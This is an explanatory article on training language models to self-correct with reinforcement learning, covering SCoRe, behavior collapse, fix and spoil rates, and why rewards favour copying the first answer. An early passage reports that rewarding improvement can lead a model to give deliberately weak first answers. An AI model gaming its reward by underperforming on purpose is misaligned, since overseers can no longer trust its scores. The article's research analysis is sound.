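# Behavior collapse and reward shaping in reinforcement learning for multi-turn self-correction

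## Training a model to answer twice, and how the result is scored

Self-correction means that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, answers a problem, reviews its answer and then answers again. The model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and a mistake early in a calculation can carry through to the end. A second attempt gives it a chance to catch the mistake. Models do this unreliably by default, so researchers have tried to teach the skill with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

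Such training often fails in one of two ways. The model may learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Or, if the trainers reward improvement between the two answers, it may learn to give a weak first answer, which leaves more room to improve. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, on which much later work builds. Its first stage keeps the first answer close to the original model's, and its second adds a bonus for improvement.

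### One problem, two attempts

An example from Kumar and colleagues shows the protocol. Given that a number n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, the model has to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7. In its first attempt, the model correctly reduces the problem to 4 · 6 · 8 and multiplies this out to 192, but it gives the remainder as 1 instead of 3 (192 = 27 · 7 + 3). The model then receives a fixed instruction, which begins "There might be an error in the solution above" and asks it to correct the error, "if any", and rewrite the solution. In its second attempt, the model replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly answers 3.

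The model's input for its second attempt is the problem, its first attempt and the instruction. The instruction is the same whether the first attempt was right or wrong, so the model has to work out for itself which it was.

The wording of the instruction still affects accuracy. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested five instructions on 11 models, using yes/no questions about short texts and keeping the first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral wording lowered it least. With wordings that pushed harder for a change of answer, the additional right answers made wrong outnumbered the additional wrong answers corrected.

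Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this setting *intrinsic self-correction* in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model revises its answer with no outside hint about whether it was right, which is harder than revising after seeing a failed software test or a search result. This restriction applies when the model is in use. During training, a program compares each attempt with a reference answer to determine the reward.

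The same 2023 work found that prompting alone did not make models correct their reasoning. Huang and colleagues asked four models to review and revise their answers. After two rounds, every model scored lower than at the start on every benchmark. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Earlier studies had reported gains, but their procedure used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so right answers were never revised. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K with this procedure, but fell to 75.1% after one round of review without it. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

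This no longer holds as a general rule. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that prompting alone now produces gains on a range of tasks, above all on logic puzzles where a model can check a proposed solution against explicit conditions. On those puzzles, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7%. Gemini Pro gained less, partly because it had few errors left to fix. *CorrectBench*, the benchmark behind *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), likewise showed only limited benefits for models already trained to reason at length. Zhang's results for 29 open models are more discouraging, with a second pass lowering accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes/no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Whether prompting helps depends heavily on the task and the model, and because it sometimes lowers accuracy, training still has plenty of room to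 improve self-correction.

### The vocabulary of the training

In reinforcement learning, the model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer given the text so far. The *outcome reward* is 1 if an attempt's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

*Policy-gradient* training turns these rewards into changes to the model. The version that Kumar and colleagues use, REINFORCE, samples an answer, scores it, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the answer becomes more or less likely in proportion to its score. In symbols, the average adjustment is

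$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y,x)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where x is the input, y the sampled answer, π the policy with parameters θ, R the reward and b a *baseline*, roughly the reward one would expect anyway. If the baseline is 0.5, a right answer raises its own probability and a wrong one lowers it with equal force. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for treating the whole answer as a single action, as this formula does, because the reward arrives only when the answer is complete. In their experiments on learning from human preferences, this simple method beat the more elaborate standard algorithm, PPO.

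Left alone, a policy can drift a long way in pursuit of reward. A *KL penalty* makes drift expensive. KL divergence is a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the reward:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here r is the outcome reward and the reference policy is a frozen model, usually the one from which training started. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become. With β = 0.01, the general setting in SCoRe's mathematics runs, an answer that is now 22,000 times likelier than under the reference model incurs a penalty of about 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. This is stricter than it may seem, because over an answer of 200 tokens a 22,000-fold increase takes a rise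 of only about 5% in the probability of each token. Training from human preferences uses the same penalty for a different reason. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward there comes from a learned model, and an unrestrained policy may exploit that model's errors.

Training is *on-policy* when the model learns from answers it has just produced, and *off-policy* when it learns from stored ones. The difference matters for self-correction because the model's mistakes change during training, so a stored collection of old mistakes stops matching the ones it currently makes.

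The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), sets the credit across turns. With two attempts, the first is credited with its own reward plus γ times the reward of the second:

$$G_1 = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2$$

The discount factor γ sets how much of the second attempt's reward is also credited to the first, from all of it at γ = 1 to none at γ = 0. Kumar and colleagues used γ = 0 in their main experiments, so the first attempt was credited only with its own reward.

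### Counting what the second attempt does

The obvious score is the *self-correction gain*, or accuracy at the second attempt minus accuracy at the first, in percentage points. This is the net effect of corrections and new errors, which need to be measured separately. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong first attempts that become right on the second attempt, and the *spoil rate* is the share of right first attempts that become wrong.

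SCoRe's starting point shows why the separation is useful. Before any self-correction training, Kumar and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash through the two-attempt protocol on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The model got 52.6% right at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second, a gain of −11.2 points. Asking it to check its work made it considerably worse. Converted from percentages into problems, the result looks like this:

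| | Second attempt right | Second attempt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 184 | 79 | 263 |
| First attempt wrong | 23 | 214 | 237 |
| Total | 207 | 293 | 500 |

The model changed 79 of its 263 right answers to wrong ones, a spoil rate of 30%. It fixed 23 of its 237 wrong answers, a fix rate of just under 10%. It was about three times as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, which suggests it had little or no ability to tell the two apart.

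The original paper gives different figures for the same events because Kumar and colleagues report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of *all* problems, with 4.6% fixed (23 of 500) and 15.8% spoiled (79 of 500). These shares can be added and subtracted directly (52.6 − 15.8 + 4.6 = 41.4), but they are easy to misread as rates, and the paper's own discussion mixes the two conventions. One sentence gives the untrained model's fix rate as 9.5%, which is a share of wrong answers (the tabulated results work out to 9.7%), and then wrongly describes the 15.8% as a share of correct answers. Stav and colleagues also report shares of all problems, while Zhang divides by the number of wrong or right first attempts, as the definitions of fix rate and spoil rate require.

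The choice of denominator matters more as models improve. A model with a fix rate of 10% gains 4.7 points from its repairs if 52.6% of its first attempts are right, but only 2 points if 80% are. Its skill at repair is the same in both cases; there is simply less to repair. Writing *a* for first-attempt accuracy, the exact relation is

$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\times\text{fix rate} \;-\; a\times\text{spoil rate}$$

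*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the break-even point from this identity. Revision raises accuracy only if the fix rate exceeds the spoil rate multiplied by a/(1−a). For the untrained Gemini model that multiplier is 1.1, so with a spoil rate of 30% it would have needed to fix a third of its mistakes to keep the same accuracy. At 75% first-attempt accuracy the multiplier is 3, and at 95% it is 19. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils more than about 5% of its right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every mistake. Comparing the gains of two models with different first-attempt accuracies is therefore a poor way to compare their skill at revising.

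Accuracy totals alone are not enough to calculate the missing rates either. Reitich examined one of the 2023 results, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of review. The model may have fixed none of its nine mistakes and made eight right answers wrong, or fixed all nine and made seventeen right answers wrong, so its fix rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

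A model can gain a lot from review and still spoil many right answers. In Zhang's experiments, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K and fixed 381 answers, but it also spoiled 19% of the answers it had right. A gain near zero can result from very different behavior. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31 on the same benchmark. OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers before and after review, because the procedure required a verdict of keep or change and kept the first answer almost everywhere, by explicit choice or by default.

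The *answer change ratio*, the share of problems on which the second final answer differs from the first, can distinguish these two cases. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tracks it during training. The ratio also counts wrong answers that change to different wrong answers, which fix and spoil rates leave out. For the untrained Gemini model, the ratio must be at least 20.4%, the sum of the fixed and spoiled shares, and is higher if any of the 214 problems that stayed wrong received a new wrong answer. A high ratio is not good in itself. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, playing the word-association game Codenames, changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and scored worse as a result.

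### Behavior collapse and its namesakes

*Behavior collapse* occurs when training produces a policy that answers once and then repeats that answer with trivial edits or none. Kumar and colleagues introduced the term, and *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses it in the same sense. The fix rate, spoil rate and answer change ratio all approach zero. First-attempt accuracy may rise at the same time, so a collapsed model can be better than the model it was trained from.

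Collapse can also look like progress in self-correction. If training only taught the untrained Gemini model to repeat its first answer, second-attempt accuracy would rise from 41.4% to 52.6%. The self-correction gain, the usual measure, would rise from −11.2 points to zero, even though the model never corrects anything.

Jiang and colleagues call behavior collapse "model collapse", but that phrase already has an unrelated meaning. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use it for a decline over generations of models. Each model learns from text that its predecessors generated, and the rarer parts of the original data gradually disappear. Researchers use the term loosely even in that field. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions, all about models learning from synthetic data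 and none about a model's second attempt at an answer.

*Entropy collapse* is more closely related to behavior collapse, since it also occurs during reinforcement learning. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how entropy usually falls sharply in training with outcome rewards, so that the model stops exploring beyond a few familiar lines of reasoning. Behavior collapse concerns the link between the two attempts, and either condition can occur without the other. A model might give a different first answer each time and still copy that answer on its second attempt. A model with almost no randomness left could make the same mistake on every first attempt and reliably correct it on the second.

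## Why imitating recorded corrections teaches minimal edits

The most direct way to teach a model to revise is to show it examples of revision. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), trainers collect texts that show the desired behavior and adjust the model to make those texts more probable. The model learns by imitation and receives no reward for what it writes. As groundwork for SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues tested two ways of assembling examples to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, both using only the model's own answers, but neither taught it to fix many more of its mistakes.

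### Two recipes for a correction

*STaR* collects real corrections by running the model through the two-attempt protocol on many MATH problems, checking both answers, and keeping only the records in which a wrong first attempt was followed by a right second one. It then fine-tunes the model on these records and repeats the cycle, for three rounds in total. Usable records are probably rare at the start, since the untrained model seldom fixes a wrong answer.

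*Pair-SFT* constructs corrections from a wrong answer and a right answer that the model gave to the same problem, placing the right one second as though it were a revision. The idea comes from Sean Welleck and colleagues, who trained a separate model as the corrector. Kumar and colleagues trained a single model, for one round, both to answer problems and to correct its answers.

Every first attempt in these two collections is wrong, so the examples never show the model when to leave an answer alone. The team therefore also trained on versions extended with right-to-right examples, in which both attempts are correct. The table gives the results on the 500 test problems. Its last two columns can be calculated from the others.

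| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Gain (points) | Fixed, share of all problems | Spoiled, share of all problems | Fix rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
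| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pair-SFT raised the gain from self-correction by 13 points, or 65 problems. Almost all of that came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which fell from 79 to 18. The number of wrong answers the model fixed rose only from 23 to 27. Plain STaR reduced the gain. Its training examples showed only changes that corrected a wrong answer, and the model changed 98 right answers to wrong ones.

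Adding right-to-right examples cut the number of right answers that STaR made wrong from 98 to 11, but it also cut the number of wrong answers that STaR fixed from 27 to 13. With these examples, Pair-SFT changed none of its 275 right answers to wrong ones and none of its 225 wrong answers to right ones. This is a clear case of behavior collapse, although the model may still have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones. It also had the highest second-attempt accuracy of the five models because its first attempts had improved, so trainers who looked only at final accuracy would have chosen a model that corrected no answers.

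### Why copying is the easy lesson

A simplified calculation, which is not from the SCoRe work, shows how imitation can end there. Suppose the model cannot tell right first attempts from wrong ones, and let *q* be the share of training examples in which the second attempt keeps the first one's final answer. If the model keeps the old answer with probability *p*, the average log-likelihood of its choice between keeping and changing is

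$$q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at *p* = *q*. The remaining probability spreads over many possible new answers. With *q* = 0.4, the old answer is therefore still the single most probable one unless some new answer also reaches 0.4. Kumar and colleagues tested their models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Under that setting, a moderate preference for the old answer can turn into a fixed rule.

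*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) treats revision as a decision to try again followed by a new attempt, and traces the weakness to how imitation assigns credit between the two. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole recorded text without separating a good decision from a good answer. As a result, the model learns to produce text that looks like reflection but gets little guidance on when to revise.

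Kumar and colleagues also measured the *edit distance* between the two attempts, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and divided it by their combined length. A ratio of zero means a verbatim copy. In their histograms, the untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing. Models trained with Pair-SFT edited somewhat more than those trained with STaR, but still conservatively.

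The answer can change even when the edit ratio is low. Plain STaR changed 25% of the test answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and changing one digit in the last line is enough to do that. The edit ratio measures how much the model rewrites, so it complements the answer change ratio but cannot replace it.

Some models hardly edit even before training. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that when the second attempt was wrong, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B had an edit ratio of 0.05 or less in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Training data recorded from such a model's own revisions would contain few substantial edits.

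### Training on mistakes the model no longer makes

Pair-SFT also suffered from *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the situations a model trains on and those it encounters in use. Its stored examples went out of date as the model changed. Kumar and colleagues tracked the correction rate on two sets of first attempts during training. The rate rose on stored attempts from the initial model, though only slightly for held-out problems, but fell substantially on attempts the model had just produced.

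Their programming experiments, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, show a similar split. After Pair-SFT, Gemini could repair 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs on the HumanEval benchmark, the revisions lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas before training they had raised it by 3.0. Distribution shift could explain this split, but other differences between the tests could also explain it. Every program in the repair test is faulty, so the model never has to decide whether to revise, and the two tests use different problems.

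Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, ran a cleaner test on three open models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku, and each correction came within a single worked solution. In a fifth of the training solutions, the team chose one to four correct steps and inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before each. They excluded the wrong steps from imitation so that the models would learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

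The models learned to correct the planted errors but did much worse on natural errors, which came from twin models trained only on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognized 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it still recognized 78% of the natural errors, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake.

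Missing examples cannot explain this, because for at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors Wu and colleagues checked, the error generator produced the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 samples. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the context in which an error appears. A model errs where it gives a wrong step a high probability, and after it outputs that it made a mistake, it may still give that step the highest probability. A random generator puts the same errors in places where the model would have gotten the step right.

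### What fresh mistakes can and cannot cure

On-policy data addresses distribution shift because the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. But it does not change which behavior satisfies the training objective. A model that gives its best answer on the first attempt and then repeats it can do as well on fresh examples as on stored ones, whether it is trained by imitation or with rewards.

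STaR's edit ratios support this distinction. They were similar on training and held-out problems, so unfamiliar material does not explain the model's small edits. Kumar and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with STaR in SCoRe's second stage, starting from the same first-stage model. The gain was 2.2 points, compared with 4.4 for the full method.

A few months before SCoRe, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, had combined imitation with on-policy mistakes in a method called RISE. The current model makes a series of attempts at a problem. For each attempt, the trainers obtain a better answer, either from a stronger model or by taking the best of 16 new samples from the model itself. They then fine-tune the model to give the better answer after its own earlier attempts, with a weight that depends on the reward:

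$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid s_t)\,e^{r_t/\tau}\Big]$$

Here, *s* is the problem together with the attempts so far, *ỹ* is the improved answer, *r* is its outcome reward, and *τ* is a constant that sets how strongly the reward counts. At *τ* = 1, a right answer gets about 2.7 times as much weight as a wrong one. In practice, Qu and colleagues centered the weights on each problem's average because easy problems otherwise dominated the training.

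They scored five successive attempts by majority vote. A vote over five answers usually beats a single answer even without any revision, so the fair comparison is with a vote over five independent first attempts. These are the results on the grade-school problems of GSM8K:

| Model | Source of better answers | Single first attempt | Vote over five independent attempts | Vote over five successive attempts |
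|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, two rounds | Stronger model | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B, one round | Stronger model | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B, one round | Itself | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, one round | Itself | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

With a stronger model as teacher, successive attempts beat independent ones by 4 to 9 points, so the models learned something about revising. When a model taught itself, revision did worse than plain voting. Llama-3-8B's first-attempt accuracy rose from 45.3% to 65.6%, but its gain from five successive attempts grew only from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Qu and colleagues expected self-teaching to need many more rounds, which they lacked the computing power to run. They also found that on-policy mistakes worked better than a stronger model's data alone, which fits the evidence on distribution shift.

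### Repetitions on open models

*Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the STaR experiments on open models and found a similar pattern. On the 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's self-correction gain was −1.2 points after STaR and −0.8 when right-to-right examples were included. Including those examples again reduced both the number of wrong answers fixed and the number of right answers spoiled.

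Llama-3-8B-Instruct is only an apparent exception. After STaR, it gained 3.7 points on MATH but lost 12.9 on GSM8K. It spoiled around 30% of its right first answers on both, but 76.0% of its first answers were right on GSM8K, compared with 22.3% on MATH. It therefore lost accuracy on GSM8K even though it fixed 33% of its wrong answers there and only 15% on MATH. Revising this indiscriminately raises accuracy only when there are few right answers to spoil.

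More corrections in the data do not seem to help either. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on long solutions that contain several candidate answers, and varied the share of solutions with a successful correction from 0 to 100%. The chance that a model went from a wrong candidate to a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no upward trend. In a separate experiment, training on solutions with more re-examination raised accuracy by 4.05 points, 3.75 of them from better first answers. Another model wrote all these solutions, so distribution shift may explain part of the result.

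Three smaller experiments show how imitation can succeed on its own terms without improving repair:

- In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), training on verified corrections made Qwen3 models steadily better at predicting held-out corrections. They nevertheless recovered from errors less often than models with the standard training. This was a pilot with at most 25 held-out questions.
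- *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B tried to correct itself more often as the share of correction examples grew, but succeeded no more often per try. The experimenters were pushing the model off topic by altering its internal activity throughout, which may have capped its success.
- On science questions from its own training set, Olmo-3-7B still turned about 29% of wrong answers right after supervised fine-tuning, the same as before, according to *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026). A self-distillation method that learned from the contexts preceding correct answers reached about 51%.

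*Self-Correction Bench* (2025), however, found that fine-tuning on error-correction texts, almost none of them mathematical, reduced models' failure to correct errors in their own output by 76%, including on mathematics. But the benchmark relies largely on planted errors, a kind that the models in the multiplication and Sudoku tests also learned to correct.

Cho and colleagues found that plain two-attempt fine-tuning gained Qwen2.5-1.5B only 0.2 points on MBPP, a programming benchmark. A separate corrector model gained 5.0 points, and ReVISE, which trains the model to emit a special token when it should revise, raised accuracy from 34.6% to 41.2%. These gains did not transfer well to two other small models. The separate corrector's gains on MBPP were −1.8 and +0.6 points, and ReVISE lowered both models' accuracy on HumanEval.

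The most substantial exception also makes the model judge its answer first. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on examples in which a written verdict, correct or wrong, follows the first attempt, and a revision follows only if the verdict is "wrong". With as many training examples as STaR, revision raised the model's accuracy on the MATH problems from 72.6% to 77.2%. STaR and verdict training each fixed 5.0% of all problems, up from 1.4% with prompting alone and no training. The share of problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.4% with prompting to 6.2% with STaR and 0.4% with verdict training.

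## Why rewarding correct answers also stops revision

On-policy reinforcement learning avoids the stale examples that limited Pair-SFT. It also rewards correct answers instead of training on recorded corrections, so the model no longer learns from examples that contain only small edits. Kumar and colleagues tried the simplest form of this training before building SCoRe, and the model still stopped revising.

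### Both attempts improve, but the gap does not

In the plain version, only second attempts earned a reward and led to updates, while first attempts served only as input. Kumar and colleagues expected the self-correction gain to grow because the objective did not directly reward better first attempts.

Both attempts became more accurate during training, but the difference between them did not increase, probably because the same parameters produce both. An update that makes a correct solution more likely given the problem, a first attempt and an instruction will usually also make it more likely given the problem alone. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a model that writes programs to reproduce charts. When the model was trained only on its second attempts, the average score of its first attempts rose from 75.2 to 79.8 out of 100.

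Kumar and colleagues also tracked how often the model changed its answer (the answer change ratio). Under plain training, this ratio fell quickly, and the model soon kept the same answer most of the time.

Training a model on single answers does not teach it to correct itself either. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues rewarded only first attempts and included no second attempts in training. This gave the best first-attempt accuracy in their comparison, 61.8%, against 60.0% for the full SCoRe method. When they then asked the model to revise its answers, its accuracy fell to 59.4%, a loss of 12 problems out of 500. The untrained model had lost 56, so training on first attempts alone removed most of the loss from revising.

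One possible reason is that the model changes fewer answers. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives some support for this, reporting that models trained on single answers tend to repeat themselves when a user asks them to try again. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the share of unique answers across turns fell from 78.0% to 65.7% after such training. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce variety between attempts even when it has never rewarded a second attempt.

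### Two strategies with the same score

Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that the training problems have "at least two equally good solutions". The model can learn to improve on its first attempt, or learn to give the best possible first answer and leave it unchanged.

Suppose a model has enough capacity to learn the answer to every training problem. It could answer every problem correctly on the first attempt and copy that answer on the second, or it could get every first attempt wrong and always correct it. Both strategies score 100% on second attempts, so a reward for correct second attempts cannot distinguish them. Their second attempts differ only on new problems, where memorized answers are useless and copying preserves every mistake, but a general skill at correction still helps. Kumar and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that only the improving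 strategy generalizes, since their own single-answer training raised first-attempt accuracy on test problems by 9.2 points, although copying cannot add to that gain on the second attempt.

If only the second attempt is rewarded, a correct answer followed by a copy earns the same total as a wrong answer followed by a correction. If both attempts are rewarded, as in the general objective from which SCoRe starts, the correct answer and its copy earn 2, while the wrong answer and its correction earn 1, so the reward favors copying.

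Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known problem in *meta-learning*, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. Yin, Tucker and colleagues described the problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019). In one of their examples, each task is to estimate how far a particular object is rotated from its standard position, which the model can infer from a few labeled images. But a model can instead memorize the standard position of each training object and ignore the labeled images. It then does well in training but fails on new objects. In self-correction, the first attempt corresponds to the labeled images, and the model can ignore it if it already knows the answer.

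This kind of memorization is possible when the tasks are *not* mutually exclusive, meaning that a single model can solve all of them without using the examples. Researchers in image classification usually prevent it by assigning the class labels at random for each task. The same picture may then belong to class 1 in one task and class 3 in another, so the model has to use the examples. Kumar and colleagues mistakenly write that memorization is likely when tasks are mutually exclusive. Their argument still holds once this condition is reversed, because the right answer to a math problem is the same whatever the first attempt was. For the same reason, there is no equivalent of shuffling the labels.

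The comparison is imperfect because the labeled images give the model information about a new object that it could not otherwise have. A first attempt comes from the model itself, so it provides worked steps to check but no outside information about the answer. Reading the context therefore probably helps less in self-correction, which would make the model even more likely to learn to ignore it.

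### What copying pays at once

The two strategies tie when the model already gets every training problem right, but that does not explain why the model would start copying long before then. The explanation depends on how the rewards for copying and revising compare earlier in training.

Let *a* be first-attempt accuracy, *f* the fix rate and *s* the spoil rate. By the break-even condition that Reitich derived, revising beats always copying only if

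$$(1-a)f>a\,s$$

During training, this condition also indicates which habit the reward will strengthen. Three ways of handling the second attempt show the size of the incentive for the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Behavior at the second attempt | Second-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|
| Revise as the untrained model does | 41.4% |
| Always copy the first answer | 52.6% |
| Keep every right answer, revise wrong ones at the untrained fix rate | 57.2% |

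Always copying the first answer immediately gains 11.2 points. Perfect judgment about when to revise would gain 15.8, so copying achieves 71% of the possible improvement without any judgment. To gain the other 4.6 points, the model must tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which the untrained model does poorly.

Copying a wrong first attempt earns no reward, so the incentive to copy comes entirely from right first attempts. If the model could recognize its mistakes, training would teach it to keep right answers and revise wrong ones. Because it mostly cannot, the copying it learns on right answers carries over to wrong ones.

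Copying is also easy for a language model. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) analyzes agents, which are models that act through software tools, when a failed action stays in the model's context. The model can see that the action failed, but its copying mechanisms can also reach the text of the action. If the copying effect is stronger, the model becomes more likely to repeat an action after seeing it fail. In intrinsic self-correction, the model sees its own answer and a remark that there might be an error, but is not told whether the answer was wrong.

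The general KL penalty does little to prevent this. If the model keeps a correct first answer 70% of the time, raising that to 100% increases the expected reward by 0.30. With β = 0.01, the smallest possible penalty for this change is 0.01 × ln(1/0.70), or about 0.004. The penalty is larger if the model also changes its wording, but the higher reward doesn't require that.

Rearranging the inequality gives the first-attempt accuracy above which copying wins:

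$$a>\frac{f}{f+s}$$

For the untrained Gemini model, revision raises accuracy only if first-attempt accuracy is below about 24%, and it was 52.6%. Pair-SFT raised this threshold to about 62%, mainly because the model changed fewer correct answers to incorrect ones, so revision then improved accuracy slightly.

The same expression appears in work on models that revise repeatedly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that the fix and spoil rates stay constant from one round to the next. Accuracy then approaches *f*/(*f* + *s*), whatever it was at the start. They estimated the rates from a single round of revision and closely predicted accuracy in the next several rounds across eight models and eight datasets. When they varied the initial accuracy, accuracy still converged to the same level. They call this level an upper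 bound, but their formula implies that a model that starts above it gets worse with every round and would do better to copy its first answer.

Training also makes the condition harder to meet, because it raises first-attempt accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.9, the fix rate has to exceed nine times the spoil rate, which is impossible at the untrained spoil rate of 30%. The fix rate may also fall during training, because the model learns the easier problems first and the remaining mistakes are harder to repair. The relevant figure is accuracy on the training problems, which can be well above test accuracy when a model sees the same problems many times.

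### How copying removes the examples of revision

A model that copies also stops producing the attempts from which it could learn to revise. To see how fast this happens, let *c* be the share of second attempts in which the model copies, and suppose that it otherwise revises as before. Its second-attempt accuracy is

$$a+(1-c)\big[(1-a)f-a\,s\big]$$

If the expression in square brackets is negative, more copying raises accuracy. For the untrained Gemini model, each 10-percentage-point increase in copying raises accuracy by 1.1 points.

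Now suppose the model gets slightly better at repair. The effect of a small increase in the fix rate on second-attempt accuracy is

$$(1-c)(1-a)$$

At the start, with no copying and *a* = 0.526, raising the fix rate by one point adds 0.47 points of accuracy. If the model copies 99% of the time, the same increase adds 0.005 points. The model then gets almost no reward for learning to repair, although the skill would be just as useful as before.

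The number of examples shrinks in the same way. Kumar and colleagues used batches of 512 in their SCoRe runs on MATH. If the attempts in training had gone like those in the test, an early batch would have contained about 24 repairs and 81 spoiled answers. Once copying reached 99%, a repair would turn up about once every four batches. Even if revision earned more reward than copying by then, the model would take a long time to learn this because it would rarely revise.

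This loss of signal is easiest to see in *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same input and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Why2Speak* (2026) explains that a group produces no update when every answer gets the same reward, even if every answer contains the same mistake and the model has the most to learn. If eight second attempts all copy the same wrong first answer, the model learns nothing from that problem. Kumar and colleagues used REINFORCE, where much the same happens once the baseline matches the reward for copying.

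Copying is thus at first the quickest improvement but then becomes hard to unlearn. Kumar and colleagues also describe this effect, writing that the two attempts become tightly coupled and that the resulting lack of exploration slows further learning. They therefore offer two explanations, the tie between strategies and the lack of exploration, but do not test them separately.

### A replication in which copying paid less

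Jiang and colleagues repeated the plain two-attempt training on open models as a baseline for their own method, which has the model revise only if it judges its first answer wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the answer change ratio fell sharply during baseline training, as it had for Gemini, and they describe this as severe collapse.

Their accuracy figures complicate that description. The table shows the self-correction gain on the 500 MATH problems, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

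| Model | Before training | After training on single answers | After plain two-attempt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

After plain two-attempt training, all three models were more accurate on the second attempt than on the first. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 64.0%. Jiang and colleagues also wrote their own version of SCoRe because the original code was not public. It did no better on this model, with 61.9% on the first attempt and 63.9% on the second.

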